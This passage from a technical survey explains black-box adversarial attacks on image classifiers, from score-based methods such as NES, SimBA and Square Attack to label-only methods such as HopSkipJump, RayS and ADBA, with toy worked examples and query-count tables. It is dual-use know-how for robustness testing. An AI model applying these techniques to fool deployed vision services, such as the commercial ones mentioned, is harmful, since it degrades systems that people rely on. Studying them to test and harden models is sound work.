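Ilyas and colleagues drew the entries of u from a normal distribution, but entries of +1 and −1 are easier to follow by hand. Take the directions (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1) and σ = 0.01. The attacker makes four queries around (0.5, 0.5, 0.5):

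| Query | Margin |
|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.51, 0.49) | 0.155 |
| (0.49, 0.49, 0.51) | 0.145 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0.51) | 0.185 |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0.49) | 0.115 |

The first pair of queries gives a rate of 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 and the second a rate of 0.07 ÷ 0.02 = 3.5. Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (3.5, −3.5, 3.5), which average to (2, −1.5, 1.5). The true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so the estimate's third entry is three times too large, but all the signs are correct, and a sign step uses only the signs. The step leads to (0.45, 0.55, 0.45), and a fifth query shows that the classifier misclassifies this input.

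Those two directions were lucky. If they had been (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), the estimate would have been (1, 1, 0.5), which has the wrong sign for x2. The step would have led to (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), where the margin is 0.075 and the label is still correct. Two directions can't determine three coefficients, and the same problem arises with a real picture because an attack uses far fewer directions than there are input values.

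The method also depends on precise scores. In the first pair, the score of the correct class is 0.5387 and then 0.5362, so a service that reported whole percentages would return 54% both times. A larger σ makes the difference easier to see, but the result is then a less accurate estimate of the gradient at the starting point. Some defences therefore alter the scores.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 1,000 pictures, each with a random target class and an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. They used 50 queries for each gradient estimate, and PGD with momentum then took a step of 0.01 based on its signs. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of pictures with a median of 11,550 queries, enough for 231 estimates. That is about 2% of the queries needed for a single full two-sided estimate. An estimate from 25 pairs of queries in 268,203 dimensions is very poor, but the attack can take many steps, and each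 one only has to help a little on average.

### Carrying the estimate forward

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) proved that NES nearly matches the least-squares estimate, which is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Using far fewer queries therefore requires prior knowledge of the gradient, and they found two kinds.

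The gradient changes slowly during an attack. The measured cosine similarity of successive gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can divide the picture into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour. With tiles of 10 by 10 pixels, this leaves a hundredth as many unknowns.

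Their attack uses bandit optimisation, a family of methods for learning when one sees only the results of one's own choices. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. In each round it draws a random direction u and makes two queries, one with the picture moved along v + δu and one along v − δu, where δ is a small number. It shifts v towards whichever direction gave the higher loss, then moves the picture one step along the new v. Each step takes two queries instead of 50.

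They compared untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 using 10,000 ImageNet pictures and a budget of 10,000 queries per picture. In the ℓ∞ norm, NES failed on 22.2% of pictures and averaged 1,735 queries when it succeeded. The running guess alone cut the failure rate to 11.6%. The average rose slightly to 1,781 because the attack also succeeded on harder pictures, but on the pictures NES had solved, the average was 1,214. Adding tiles lowered the failure rate to 4.6% and the average to 1,117, or 703 on the pictures NES had solved.

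### Keeping a change if it helps

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) takes the second route, which needs no gradient estimate. Its attack, SimBA, starts with a fixed set of directions at right angles to one another, such as changes to single pixel values. It picks a direction at random and adds a small step along it. If the score of the correct class falls, the attack keeps the step. If not, it tries the opposite step, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction. It never uses a direction twice.

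On the three-input classifier, with steps of 0.05, the attack might take the values in order and try raising each one first. Raising x1 increases the margin to 0.25, so the attack lowers x1 instead, which gives a margin of 0.05. Raising x2 reduces the margin to zero. Raising x3 increases it, but lowering x3 reduces it to −0.025, so the attack has found the adversarial corner in five queries after the first.

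SimBA averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. Its search directions are orthogonal, so T updates of size s change the image by at most s·√T in the ℓ2 norm. With Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, 625 accepted updates reach an ℓ2 bound of 5. SimBA keeps a step if it lowers the score of the correct class, but that score is a weaker guide to progress than the margin between it and the runner-up's score. If the correct class drops from 0.50 to 0.49 while the runner-up drops from 0.40 to 0.38, SimBA keeps the step even though the margin has grown from 0.10 to 0.11.

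The choice of directions affects both the number of queries and the success rate. Guo and colleagues also tried broad wave patterns taken from the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes a picture as a sum of waves. On an example picture, 98% of these directions lowered the correct class's score when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, the pixel version averaged 1,665 queries and the DCT version 1,283. The medians were lower, at 944 and 582, because a few difficult pictures pull the averages up. Restricting the search to broad waves can also make it miss a solution. In targeted attacks, the DCT version had the lower median, 4,854 queries against 7,038, but it still failed on about 2.5% of pictures after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on all of them.

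SimBA moves in one direction at a time and needs hundreds of updates to make a large change. SignHunter, introduced by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, moves every value by the full ε from the first query. It starts with an arbitrary guess at the sign of each value's change. It flips all the signs, then those in the first half of the picture, then the second half, then each quarter, and so on down to single values. After each flip it queries the model, and it undoes the flip if the loss has fallen.

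SignHunter was presented as a way to estimate the signs of the gradient, so it belongs partly to the first route, but it works by trying a change and keeping it if it helps. Whether flipping a large block helps depends on the combined effect of its values, and those that affect the loss more strongly count for more. Suppose all the values matter equally and the first guess is right throughout one half of the picture and wrong throughout the other. SignHunter then finds every sign in three queries, whereas flipping the signs one by one could take as many queries as there are values. Real pictures are never this regular, and SignHunter is guaranteed to do at least as well as FGSM only after at least twice as many queries as there are values, or over half a million queries for Inception-v3.

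In practice, SignHunter often succeeds much sooner. On an ordinary MNIST model with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, it fooled the model on every picture with an average of 12 queries. A harder test was a public challenge built on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with an ℓ∞ bound of 8 brightness steps out of 255. Allowed 5,000 queries per picture, SignHunter reduced the model's accuracy to 47.16%. White-box PGD with ten restarts of 20 steps reduced it to 45.71%, and the best attack prepared on a stand-in model reduced it only to 63.39%. On this model, an attack using scores was therefore almost as effective as one using the gradient, but it took up to 5,000 forward passes per picture, compared with 200 forward and 200 backward passes for PGD.

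SignHunter is weaker in the ℓ2 norm because it always changes every pixel by the same amount. An ℓ2 bound of 3 on an MNIST image therefore allows it to change each pixel by only about 0.1. Under the same bound, other attacks can make larger changes to the few pixels that matter most.

### Square Attack

Like SignHunter, the ℓ∞ version of *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) moves every value by ε, but it does not use fixed blocks.

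1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, choose +ε or −ε at random for each of red, green and blue, and add it to the original values. Clip the result to between 0 and 1 and query the model.
2. Choose a random position for a square. Its area is a fraction p of the picture, initially 5%, so on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels the first squares measure 50 by 50.
3. For each colour, choose a sign at random and set the change to +ε or −ε throughout the square, whatever it was before. Leave the rest of the picture alone.
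4. Query the new picture. Keep it if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise go back to the previous picture.
5. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise return to the second step.

With a query budget of 10,000, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 rounds. The side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 35, then 25, and finally to 3. This lets the attack make big changes early, when almost any change might help, and small corrections later. Each round uses one query, and a later square can overwrite an earlier one. SimBA can't revise its steps because it never returns to a direction it has used.

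Square updates suit image networks, whose first layer usually slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Changing a patch of pixels by a constant amount affects a filter most when the filter lies entirely inside the patch. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a square holds more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. For example, a 3 by 3 filter fits in 16 positions inside a square of 6 by 6 pixels, but in only 10 inside a strip of 3 by 12.

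The complete attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Using rectangles instead of squares raised the average to 93, and scattering the same number of pixels at random raised it to 339. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26. None of these versions failed on any picture, so the choices affected only the number of queries.

The main comparison tests untargeted attacks on three ordinary models, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Each table cell gives the average and median number of queries for successful attacks, along with the failure rate.

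| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, with tiles | 957 / 218 / 3.4% | 727 / 136 / 1.4% | 394 / 36 / 2.0% |
| SignHunter | 471 / 95 / 1.0% | 129 / 39 / 0.1% | 95 / 43 / 0.3% |
| Square Attack | 197 / 24 / 0.3% | 73 / 11 / 0.0% | 31 / 1 / 0.0% |

A median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone fooled the model on at least half the pictures, before the search began. The low count is due to the model and the bound as much as the attack. A change of 0.05 is nearly 13 brightness steps, and these models weren't trained against adversarial examples. A tester shouldn't expect such low counts on a hardened model.

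Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, repeated part of the comparison on the same three models. Square Attack's results were similar to the earlier ones, with averages of 217, 78 and 31 queries. Bandits did worse than before, averaging 1,339 queries on Inception-v3 and failing on 8.4% of pictures, and NES averaged 1,763 and failed on 13.2%. Wang also tried to improve Square Attack, but placing 16 squares per round instead of one roughly doubled the number of queries, and other schedules for shrinking the squares made only a small difference.

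Under an ℓ2 bound, the attacker can't set every value independently, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore picks two windows, removes the change from one and uses the ℓ2 norm this frees to strengthen the change in the other. With an ℓ2 bound of 5 on Inception-v3, it failed on 7.1% of pictures, while SimBA's DCT version failed on 35.5%. On the pictures where these two attacks and Bandits all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. When each attack is averaged over all its own successes, SimBA has the lower figure, 651 queries against 1,100.

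SimBA's results differ between papers. On ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues found that the DCT version failed on 2.2% of pictures, while Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it failed on 12.7%. This is probably because Guo and colleagues reported the average size of the changes, while the later test counted every change larger than 5 as a failure. The figures for Bandits on the same network also differ widely, with an average of 5,251 queries in Guo and colleagues' paper and 939 in the later one. Query counts for a rival attack depend on how well the testers set it up, so counts from different papers don't give a reliable ranking.

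### Help from a surrogate model

All these attacks start with no information about the target's gradient. An attacker who has a surrogate model can use its gradient as a first guess, then check and correct that guess with queries to the target.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, built the guess into random-direction sampling. Their method, P-RGF, compares each changed picture with the unchanged one instead of using opposite pairs, and it tilts the random directions towards the surrogate's gradient:

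u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

Here v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and w is a random direction of length 1 at right angles to it. The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the surrogate, to 1, which relies on it entirely. The best weight depends on the number of input values D, the number of sampled directions q and the cosine similarity α between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Cheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for it, with two thresholds:

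- if α² is at most 1/(D + 2q − 2), the best λ is 0;
- if α² is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), the best λ is 1, and the attack uses v as its estimate without sampling any directions.

For Inception-v3 and 50 directions, the thresholds for α are about 0.002 and 0.019. A surrogate whose gradient is almost at right angles to the target's, with a cosine of 0.02, is therefore a better guide than 50 random queries. This is due as much to how little an attacker learns from 50 queries in so large a space as to how good surrogates are.

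The attacker doesn't know α but can estimate it. They move the picture slightly along v and query it to measure how fast the loss changes in that direction, then query a few random directions to estimate the length of the target's gradient. Dividing the first result by the second gives an estimate of α. If it is negative, the attacker reverses v. The gradient's length usually changes slowly, so the attacker measures it only occasionally. Mahmood and Rathbun note that the surrogate in the ImageNet tests was ResNet-152, a large classifier.

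*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) combines surrogates with SimBA's rule of keeping any change that helps the attack. It reports that surrogates trained on the same problem as the target are enough for extremely effective score-based attacks. It also tests whether a fixed set of directions learned from many gradients works as well as a gradient computed for each picture. The learned set clearly beat single pixels but did no better than SimBA's wave patterns. A surrogate therefore seems to help because its gradient is specific to the picture being attacked.

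*Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning* (2023) replaces the surrogate's gradient with a generator, a network that outputs a complete change to the picture. Its method, MCG, trains the generator by attacking surrogates on many pictures. The attacker can then send the changed pictures directly to the target, as a transfer attack, or use the generator's changes to set the starting point of an ordinary query attack. The attacker also uses the target's outputs to update the generator, so that later changes suit the target better than they suit the surrogates.

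Query counts leave out the work of obtaining a surrogate. Andriushchenko and colleagues raise this objection to surrogate-assisted attacks and note that training a surrogate is particularly demanding at the scale of ImageNet. An attacker who can download a suitable model avoids almost all of this work. One who has to train it on the target's own outputs needs extra queries, but only once. *Prior Convictions* points out that the approach therefore becomes more favourable as the number of images to attack grows.

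Adversarial examples that fool a surrogate may not fool the target. Chen and colleagues trained surrogates with the same architecture as their targets, and training took six minutes for MNIST and eight for CIFAR-10. Targeted Carlini-Wagner examples made on these surrogates fooled the target in 26.7% of attempts on MNIST and 5.3% on CIFAR-10. ZOO, which queried the targets directly, succeeded in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10.

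The three-input classifier shows how a surrogate can mislead an attacker. Suppose the surrogate's coefficients are (1, 1, 1). Their cosine similarity with the true coefficients is 0.38, which looks helpful, but the second sign is wrong. The sign step leads to (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), where the target still classifies the input correctly with a margin of 0.075, and a pure transfer attack ends there. A score-based attacker sees that the margin has halved and continues from that point. Raising x2 to 0.55 takes one more query and brings the margin to −0.025.

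A defender can cause the same mismatch on purpose by training the target on adversarial examples made with other models. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly attacked an ImageNet model trained this way, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.0625. Its error rate was about 27% on unaltered pictures, and the strongest of a series of transfer attacks had raised that only to 33.4%, which made the model look robust. SignHunter, which uses no surrogate, raised it to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.75% after 1,000.

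### Newer attacks

The older methods are still the standard attacks for testing new defences. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), for example, traces the widely used gradient estimator to the work on NES and cites SimBA and Square Attack for the rule of keeping a change that helps the attack.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. The attack alters the diffusion model's internal representation of a picture instead of the pixels, and uses 360 or 720 queries per picture. These counts aren't directly comparable with Square Attack's, because a small change in that representation is not the same as a small change in every pixel.

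The paper includes a toy experiment with a small neural network as the target and a linear classifier as the surrogate. Following the surrogate's gradient fooled the target in 29% of 100 runs, because the attack often crossed the surrogate's decision boundary without crossing the target's. NES with eight queries per step fooled the target in only 10%, because each step of the diffusion model moved the sample back towards its original class, even though NES followed the target's own gradient.

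## Testing a model through its predicted label

A decision-based attacker who queries the three-input classifier at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) learns only that the label is correct. The label stays the same if the attacker raises x1 by 0.01 or makes any other change that moves no value by more than 0.042, so the attacker cannot tell from these queries which way to move.

An answer of "right label" or "wrong label" gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Queries far from the decision boundary reveal little because the attacker can predict nearly every answer. A decision-based attacker therefore tries to find the boundary quickly and then makes most queries near it, where either answer is possible.

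To find the decision boundary, a decision-based attack needs an input that the model already misclassifies. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives every pixel a random value and repeats until the model returns a wrong label. For a targeted attack, it starts from a picture of the target class. The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the starting input and the original. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

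The three-input classifier misclassifies (0, 0, 0), where its margin is −0.6. The label changes at (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) on the line from there to the original. This point is 0.173 from the original in the ℓ2 norm and 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, which is twice the perturbation bound. The attack must then find a boundary point closer to the original.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for closer points by trial and error. Each round has up to two queries:

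1. Draw a random change and scale it to a small fraction of the current distance from the original. Adjust it so that the new picture is exactly as far from the original as the old one, then query the new picture. If its label is correct, drop it and draw again.
2. If the new picture still fools the model, move it slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the result if the label is still wrong.

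The attack uses the predicted labels to set both step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the picture misclassified. The attack shortens the step if far fewer do and lengthens it if half or more do. It adjusts the step towards the original in the same way, and has converged when that step shrinks to almost nothing.

The method works with any yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the correct class is missing from the top five labels. Its changes to the pictures were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the mean squared change per value had a median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ over 250 pictures, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. Ten runs on one picture ended at essentially two solutions, about equally far from the original.

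The Boundary Attack needed far more computation than the two gradient-based attacks. On ResNet-50, it used an average of 1.2 million forward passes per picture over 20 pictures, while the Carlini-Wagner attack used 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes and DeepFool used about 7 forward and 37 backward. At ten queries a second, the Boundary Attack would take 33 hours per picture. That figure is for running it to convergence, but most of the visible improvement comes early. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture was clearly a tiger cat to a human, while the model still classified it as a Dalmatian.

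### Estimating which way the boundary faces

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that restores the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, point out that these failures are informative too, because they show on which side of the boundary a point lies. Their attack, HopSkipJump, queries many points around a boundary point x_t and combines all the answers into one direction:

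ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) · u_b

The u_b are B random directions of length 1, δ is a small radius, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the point and −1 if it doesn't. The sum adds the directions that fool the model and subtracts those that don't. On average, the result is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the misclassified side.

The formula resembles the NES estimate, with a label in place of a measured change in the loss. To try it on the three-input classifier, take the boundary point (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) and four directions with entries of +1 and −1, with steps of 0.01:

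| Query | Margin (hidden) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (0.41, 0.41, 0.41) | 0.015 | correct |
| (0.41, 0.41, 0.39) | 0.005 | correct |
| (0.41, 0.39, 0.41) | 0.035 | correct |
| (0.39, 0.41, 0.41) | −0.025 | wrong |

Reversing the first three directions and averaging all four gives (−1, 0, 0). The true normal is proportional to (−2, 1, −0.5), so the cosine similarity is 0.87. The estimate contains no information about x2 or x3. The second and third queries changed the margin by very different amounts, but they returned the same label, so they count equally. More samples would not supply the missing information if the directions were still made only of +1 and −1, because x1 alone would decide every label. HopSkipJump avoids this problem by drawing its directions uniformly from a sphere.

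The attack then takes a step along the estimate and uses a binary search towards the original to return to the boundary. In the example, a step of length 0.173 leads to (0.227, 0.4, 0.4), and the search ends near (0.417, 0.470, 0.470). The ℓ2 distance from the original falls from 0.173 to 0.093, and the smallest possible is 0.065. For attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, HopSkipJump steps along the signs of the estimate instead.

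*PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random answers, lists HopSkipJump's main settings for d input values:

- the number of samples in step t grows in proportion to √t;
- the length of step t is the current distance from the original divided by √t;
- the binary search stops when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) times the current distance;
- the sampling radius δ is √d times that interval.

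With these settings, each binary search takes about 26 queries for a picture with 150,528 values. If the first step uses 100 samples, 25 steps use about 8,600 samples and about 650 queries for binary searches, so more than 90% of the queries go into estimating the normal. The samples within a step don't depend on one another's answers, so the attacker can send them in batches, whereas the Boundary Attack has to wait for each answer before choosing its next query.

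The binary search needs to be this exact because random directions in a space with so many dimensions run almost parallel to the boundary. A sample at radius δ typically moves only about δ/√d toward or away from the boundary, so the search stops at that width. If the starting point were much further from the boundary, the model would give nearly every sample the same label.

At an ℓ2 distance of 10, each sample changes a typical pixel value by less than a millionth, while one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. A service that accepts only such files would therefore receive identical pictures. With these settings, the attack needs a model that accepts unrounded values. A tester who first saves the queries as ordinary images will get a misleading failure.

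Chen and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, suitable step sizes and a smooth boundary, the method converges to a point where the line back to the original input meets the boundary at right angles. The closest boundary point has this property, but points further away can have it too, so the attack can stop before it reaches the closest one.

TtBA, a 2025 attack by Liu and colleagues from the group that made ADBA, addresses this weakness. It forms each new direction as a weighted combination of the current direction and the estimated normal, using a "two-third" rule. It also checks the boundary's curvature to detect when the search is stuck. In their test on ResNet-50, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, TtBA did better than HopSkipJump only with the larger query budget. Within 5,000 queries, TtBA succeeded on 67.5% of images and HopSkipJump on 21.0%, but within 100 queries the rates were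 7.5% and 15.0%.

### Turning labels into distances

A third group of attacks replaces the label with a number that changes gradually. For a direction v, let g(v) be the distance from the original x to the decision boundary along v:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the model mislabels x + r·v

The attack then looks for the direction with the smallest g. Unlike the label, g usually changes a little when v changes a little, so the attacker can improve v with score-based methods. But the model doesn't return g, so the attacker has to measure it with a binary search along the ray from x in direction v.

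The first attack of this kind, Opt, estimates the gradient of g from differences. For a random direction n and a small number τ, it computes

( g(v + τn) − g(v) ) / τ

and uses the result as the weight of n, as NES does with the loss. Every new value of g takes another binary search. At ten queries per search, 200 random directions would take 2,000 queries for a single step.

Sign-OPT, the successor to Opt, checks only whether g rises or falls, which takes one query per direction. The attacker already knows the distance g(v). They tilt v slightly towards n, move that distance along the tilted direction and query the model on the picture there. If the model still mislabels it, the boundary is nearer in the new direction; otherwise it is further away. Sign-OPT adds the directions that bring the boundary nearer, subtracts the others and moves v in the resulting direction. Liu and colleagues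 report that it typically uses 200 directions per step, so a step takes about 200 queries plus a few to measure g again.

The one-query comparison assumes that the ray crosses the boundary only once. In a deep network, a ray can enter a misclassified region, leave it and enter another. A binary search may then find a crossing other than the first, and a correct label at the tested distance doesn't rule out a nearer crossing. These attacks can still show that a model is vulnerable, because a query has confirmed that the model misclassifies each picture they return, but their estimate of the smallest distance may be too high.

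### Searching by sign flips

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) still uses g but does not estimate gradients. Successful white-box attacks in the ℓ∞ norm mostly end at corners of the permitted region, where every input value has changed by the maximum allowed amount. RayS therefore considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1. The distance r is then the ℓ∞ size of the change before clipping.

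The search starts with the direction (1, 1, …, 1), which brightens the whole picture. It then flips blocks of signs in the same order as SignHunter, from the whole picture down to ever smaller parts, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. RayS has to judge each flip from labels, and it does so in two stages:

1. Query the new direction at the current best distance. If the label there is correct, drop the direction.
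2. If the label is wrong, find the boundary in the new direction with a binary search between zero and the current best distance.

On the three-input classifier, the starting direction (+1, +1, +1) never reaches a wrong label, because brightening all the values raises the margin. Flipping all three signs gives (−1, −1, −1), along which the margin falls by 1.5 per unit of distance, so the boundary is at 0.15 ÷ 1.5 = 0.1. One query at the far end of the ray shows that this direction reaches a wrong label, and ten more locate the boundary to within 0.001.

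With so few values, the attacker can now flip them one at a time:

| Direction tried | Label at distance 0.1 | Boundary | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1, −1) | correct | none | 1 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | wrong | 0.043 | 1 + 7 |

The attacker needs one query to reject the first flip. The second flip passes the check, so the attacker uses a binary search to find the distance to its boundary, which takes seven more queries for a precision of 0.001. That distance is 0.15 ÷ 3.5 = 0.043, within the perturbation bound of 0.05. An attacker who only wants an adversarial example can stop at the fourth query of the search, which already fools the model at a distance of about 0.044. One further query, at 0.043, would reject the remaining flip, (−1, +1, +1), whose boundary is at 0.06.

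Most flips don't help once the search has found a good direction, so the one-query check saves many queries. RayS also has no step size or sampling radius to choose. Chen and Gu proved that a version flipping one value at a time, given enough queries, ends at a direction that no single flip can improve. A better direction may still exist, but reaching it would take two or more flips at once.

### Comparing directions without measuring them

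Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, ask whether the attack needs to measure distances at all. Early in a search the boundary is often far outside the perturbation bound, and knowing its position to within 0.001 is then of little use. Their attack takes two new directions, made by flipping two neighbouring blocks, and queries both at the current best distance. There are three possible results:

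- If both labels are correct, it keeps the old direction.
- If exactly one label is wrong, it adopts that direction.
- If both are wrong, it tries both directions at a smaller distance and adjusts the distance until only one of them fools the model.

In the third case, the number of queries depends on the next distance tested. Let a be the probability that the boundary in a random direction lies within that distance. If the two directions are independent, the test separates them with probability 2a(1 − a). This probability reaches its maximum of ½ at a = ½, so the best distance to test is the median of the possible boundary distances. The attack then needs two tests on average, or four queries, since each test takes two.

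The basic version, ADBA, tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. A second version, ADBA-md, estimates the median from a curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured boundary distances. On six ImageNet models, ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8 queries per round and ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9. Both figures include rounds that end after the first two queries, so they are only a loose test of the prediction of four. ADBA-md reduced the distance by less in each round, so it needed more rounds, but it used fewer queries in total.

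Wang and colleagues compare these figures with the roughly ten queries that one RayS binary search takes. This exaggerates the difference, because RayS drops most directions after a single query. Total query counts are a fairer measure, and on the six models, ADBA-md's average was 42% to 65% of RayS's.

The three-input classifier shows how the shortcut can lead the attack to a worse direction. Suppose the best direction so far is (−1, −1, −1), with a distance of 0.1, and the attack flips x1 and x2 separately. It needs only two queries to choose (−1, +1, −1), compared with nine for RayS. But it still records a distance of 0.1, because it hasn't measured the new direction's boundary, which is at 0.043. If it next compares flips of x1 and x3, only (−1, +1, +1) fools the model at 0.1. The attack adopts this direction, although its boundary is at 0.06, farther away than the 0.043 of the direction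 it replaces. Wang and colleagues knew that their method doesn't compare the new direction with the old one. In preliminary tests, adding that comparison took twice as many queries and improved the result very little.

They also compared the main attacks on 1,000 correctly classified pictures per model, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a query budget of 10,000. The table shows results for three of the six models. Each cell gives the average and median query counts over successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

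| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 1,473 / 1,191 / 25.1% | 2,097 / 1,387 / 9.2% | 3,292 / 2,158 / 16.2% |
| Sign-OPT | 2,575 / 1,765 / 42.5% | 3,042 / 1,727 / 22.5% | 3,499 / 1,969 / 30.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 589 / 324 / 29.5% | 1,220 / 401 / 12.7% | 997 / 422 / 18.8% |
| RayS | 470 / 295 / 100% | 1,244 / 721 / 98.8% | 1,005 / 414 / 98.8% |
| ADBA-md | 198 / 115 / 100% | 686 / 273 / 99.3% | 652 / 202 / 99.8% |

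HopSkipJump and RayS have similar average query counts on ResNet-50, but HopSkipJump succeeded on about one picture in eight and RayS on nearly all of them. Sign-OPT has a higher average than Opt because it also succeeded on harder pictures. The large gap between the first three attacks and the last two is partly due to the norm. Chen and Gu note that Opt, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump were designed for the ℓ2 norm and that their ℓ∞ versions were never optimised for the ℓ∞ norm.

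### A first direction from the picture itself

RayS and ADBA both start by brightening the whole picture, whatever it shows. Liu and colleagues replace this with a direction computed from the picture's own statistics. Their attack, DPAttack, computes it without any queries:

1. Convert the picture into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and cut each into square blocks, for example of 8 by 8 pixels.
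2. Use the discrete cosine transform to describe each block as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. For each pattern, calculate how much its strength varies from block to block, as a standard deviation σ.
4. Add random noise to each pattern's strength in every block, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
5. Convert the result back into pixels and record whether each value rose or fell. These signs are the first direction.

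Patterns that vary a lot across the picture receive more noise. In ordinary photographs these are usually the broad patterns, so the direction is mostly patches where neighbouring pixels share a sign.

The starting points were much closer to the original image than those of older methods. On ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.078 along the new direction, compared with 0.315 to 0.518 for five other starting rules, including those of RayS and ADBA. With a perturbation bound of 0.05, a starting point at 0.078 needs only a little refinement.

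Liu and colleagues attribute the good starting points to a match between the picture's statistics and the model's weaknesses. They added noise to one wave pattern at a time in 1,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how much the loss rose. For a vision transformer, the correlation between this sensitivity and the variation in clean pictures ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across the three channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which matters most to every model they tested. The match therefore can't fully explain the good starting points on ResNet-50.

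Patches of equal sign may explain more of the improvement than the frequency statistics do. Liu and colleagues also tried two directions that don't use the statistics, one made from long runs of equal sign and one from coloured squares like those of Square Attack. These directions gave average distances of 0.108 and 0.091, so most of the improvement over the older starting rules appeared without the statistics.

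The full attack includes one of these alternatives. It tries several block sizes, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model and 25 on an adversarially trained one. It then compares the frequency-based direction with a smoothed version of the coloured squares and starts from whichever reaches the boundary sooner.

DPAttack also changes the search that follows. RayS and ADBA cut the direction into equal blocks without regard to patch boundaries, so a block may contain parts of several patches, some with the right sign and some with the wrong one. Flipping the block corrects some signs and spoils others, and the effects partly cancel. DPAttack instead treats each unbroken run of equal signs as one unit. It flips large groups of runs first and smaller groups later, and splits a run only when it has no other options left. For an ImageNet picture, this reduces 150,528 signs to about 20,000,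 11,000 or 6,000 runs, for block sizes of 4, 8 and 16 pixels respectively.

The search compares groups in pairs, as ADBA does. But if only one of the two directions fools the model, DPAttack also compares it with a stored direction that was the only one to succeed in an earlier pair. This keeps some of the good directions that ADBA would discard.

The two changes depend on each other. Liu and colleagues tested them separately on a vision transformer with a query budget of 500:

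| First direction | ADBA's search | Search over runs |
|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Frequency-based | 75.5% | 85.5% |

With ADBA's search, the much closer starting point didn't raise the success rate. The search over runs didn't help either when every sign was the same, because the signs then formed a single run. Using both added 10 percentage points to the success rate. Each test used only 200 pictures, so small differences between the other figures mean little.

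Liu and colleagues support the design with theorems about how well the search matches the signs of the true gradient. In their tests, the attack's advantage over ADBA was largest at small query budgets and also held on four commercial services.

### Reaching one chosen label

RayS and its successors work well in untargeted attacks because most directions lead to some wrong label. In a targeted attack, a ray from the original input rarely reaches the chosen class. The distance g is infinite for every ray that misses, so the attack can't compare those directions.

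GuidedRay (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one or more pictures of the target class. It subtracts the original from such a picture and keeps only the sign of each difference, not its size, so the resulting direction may miss the target class. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these directions reached the target label at some distance. That is about twenty times the rate for directions from unrelated pictures.

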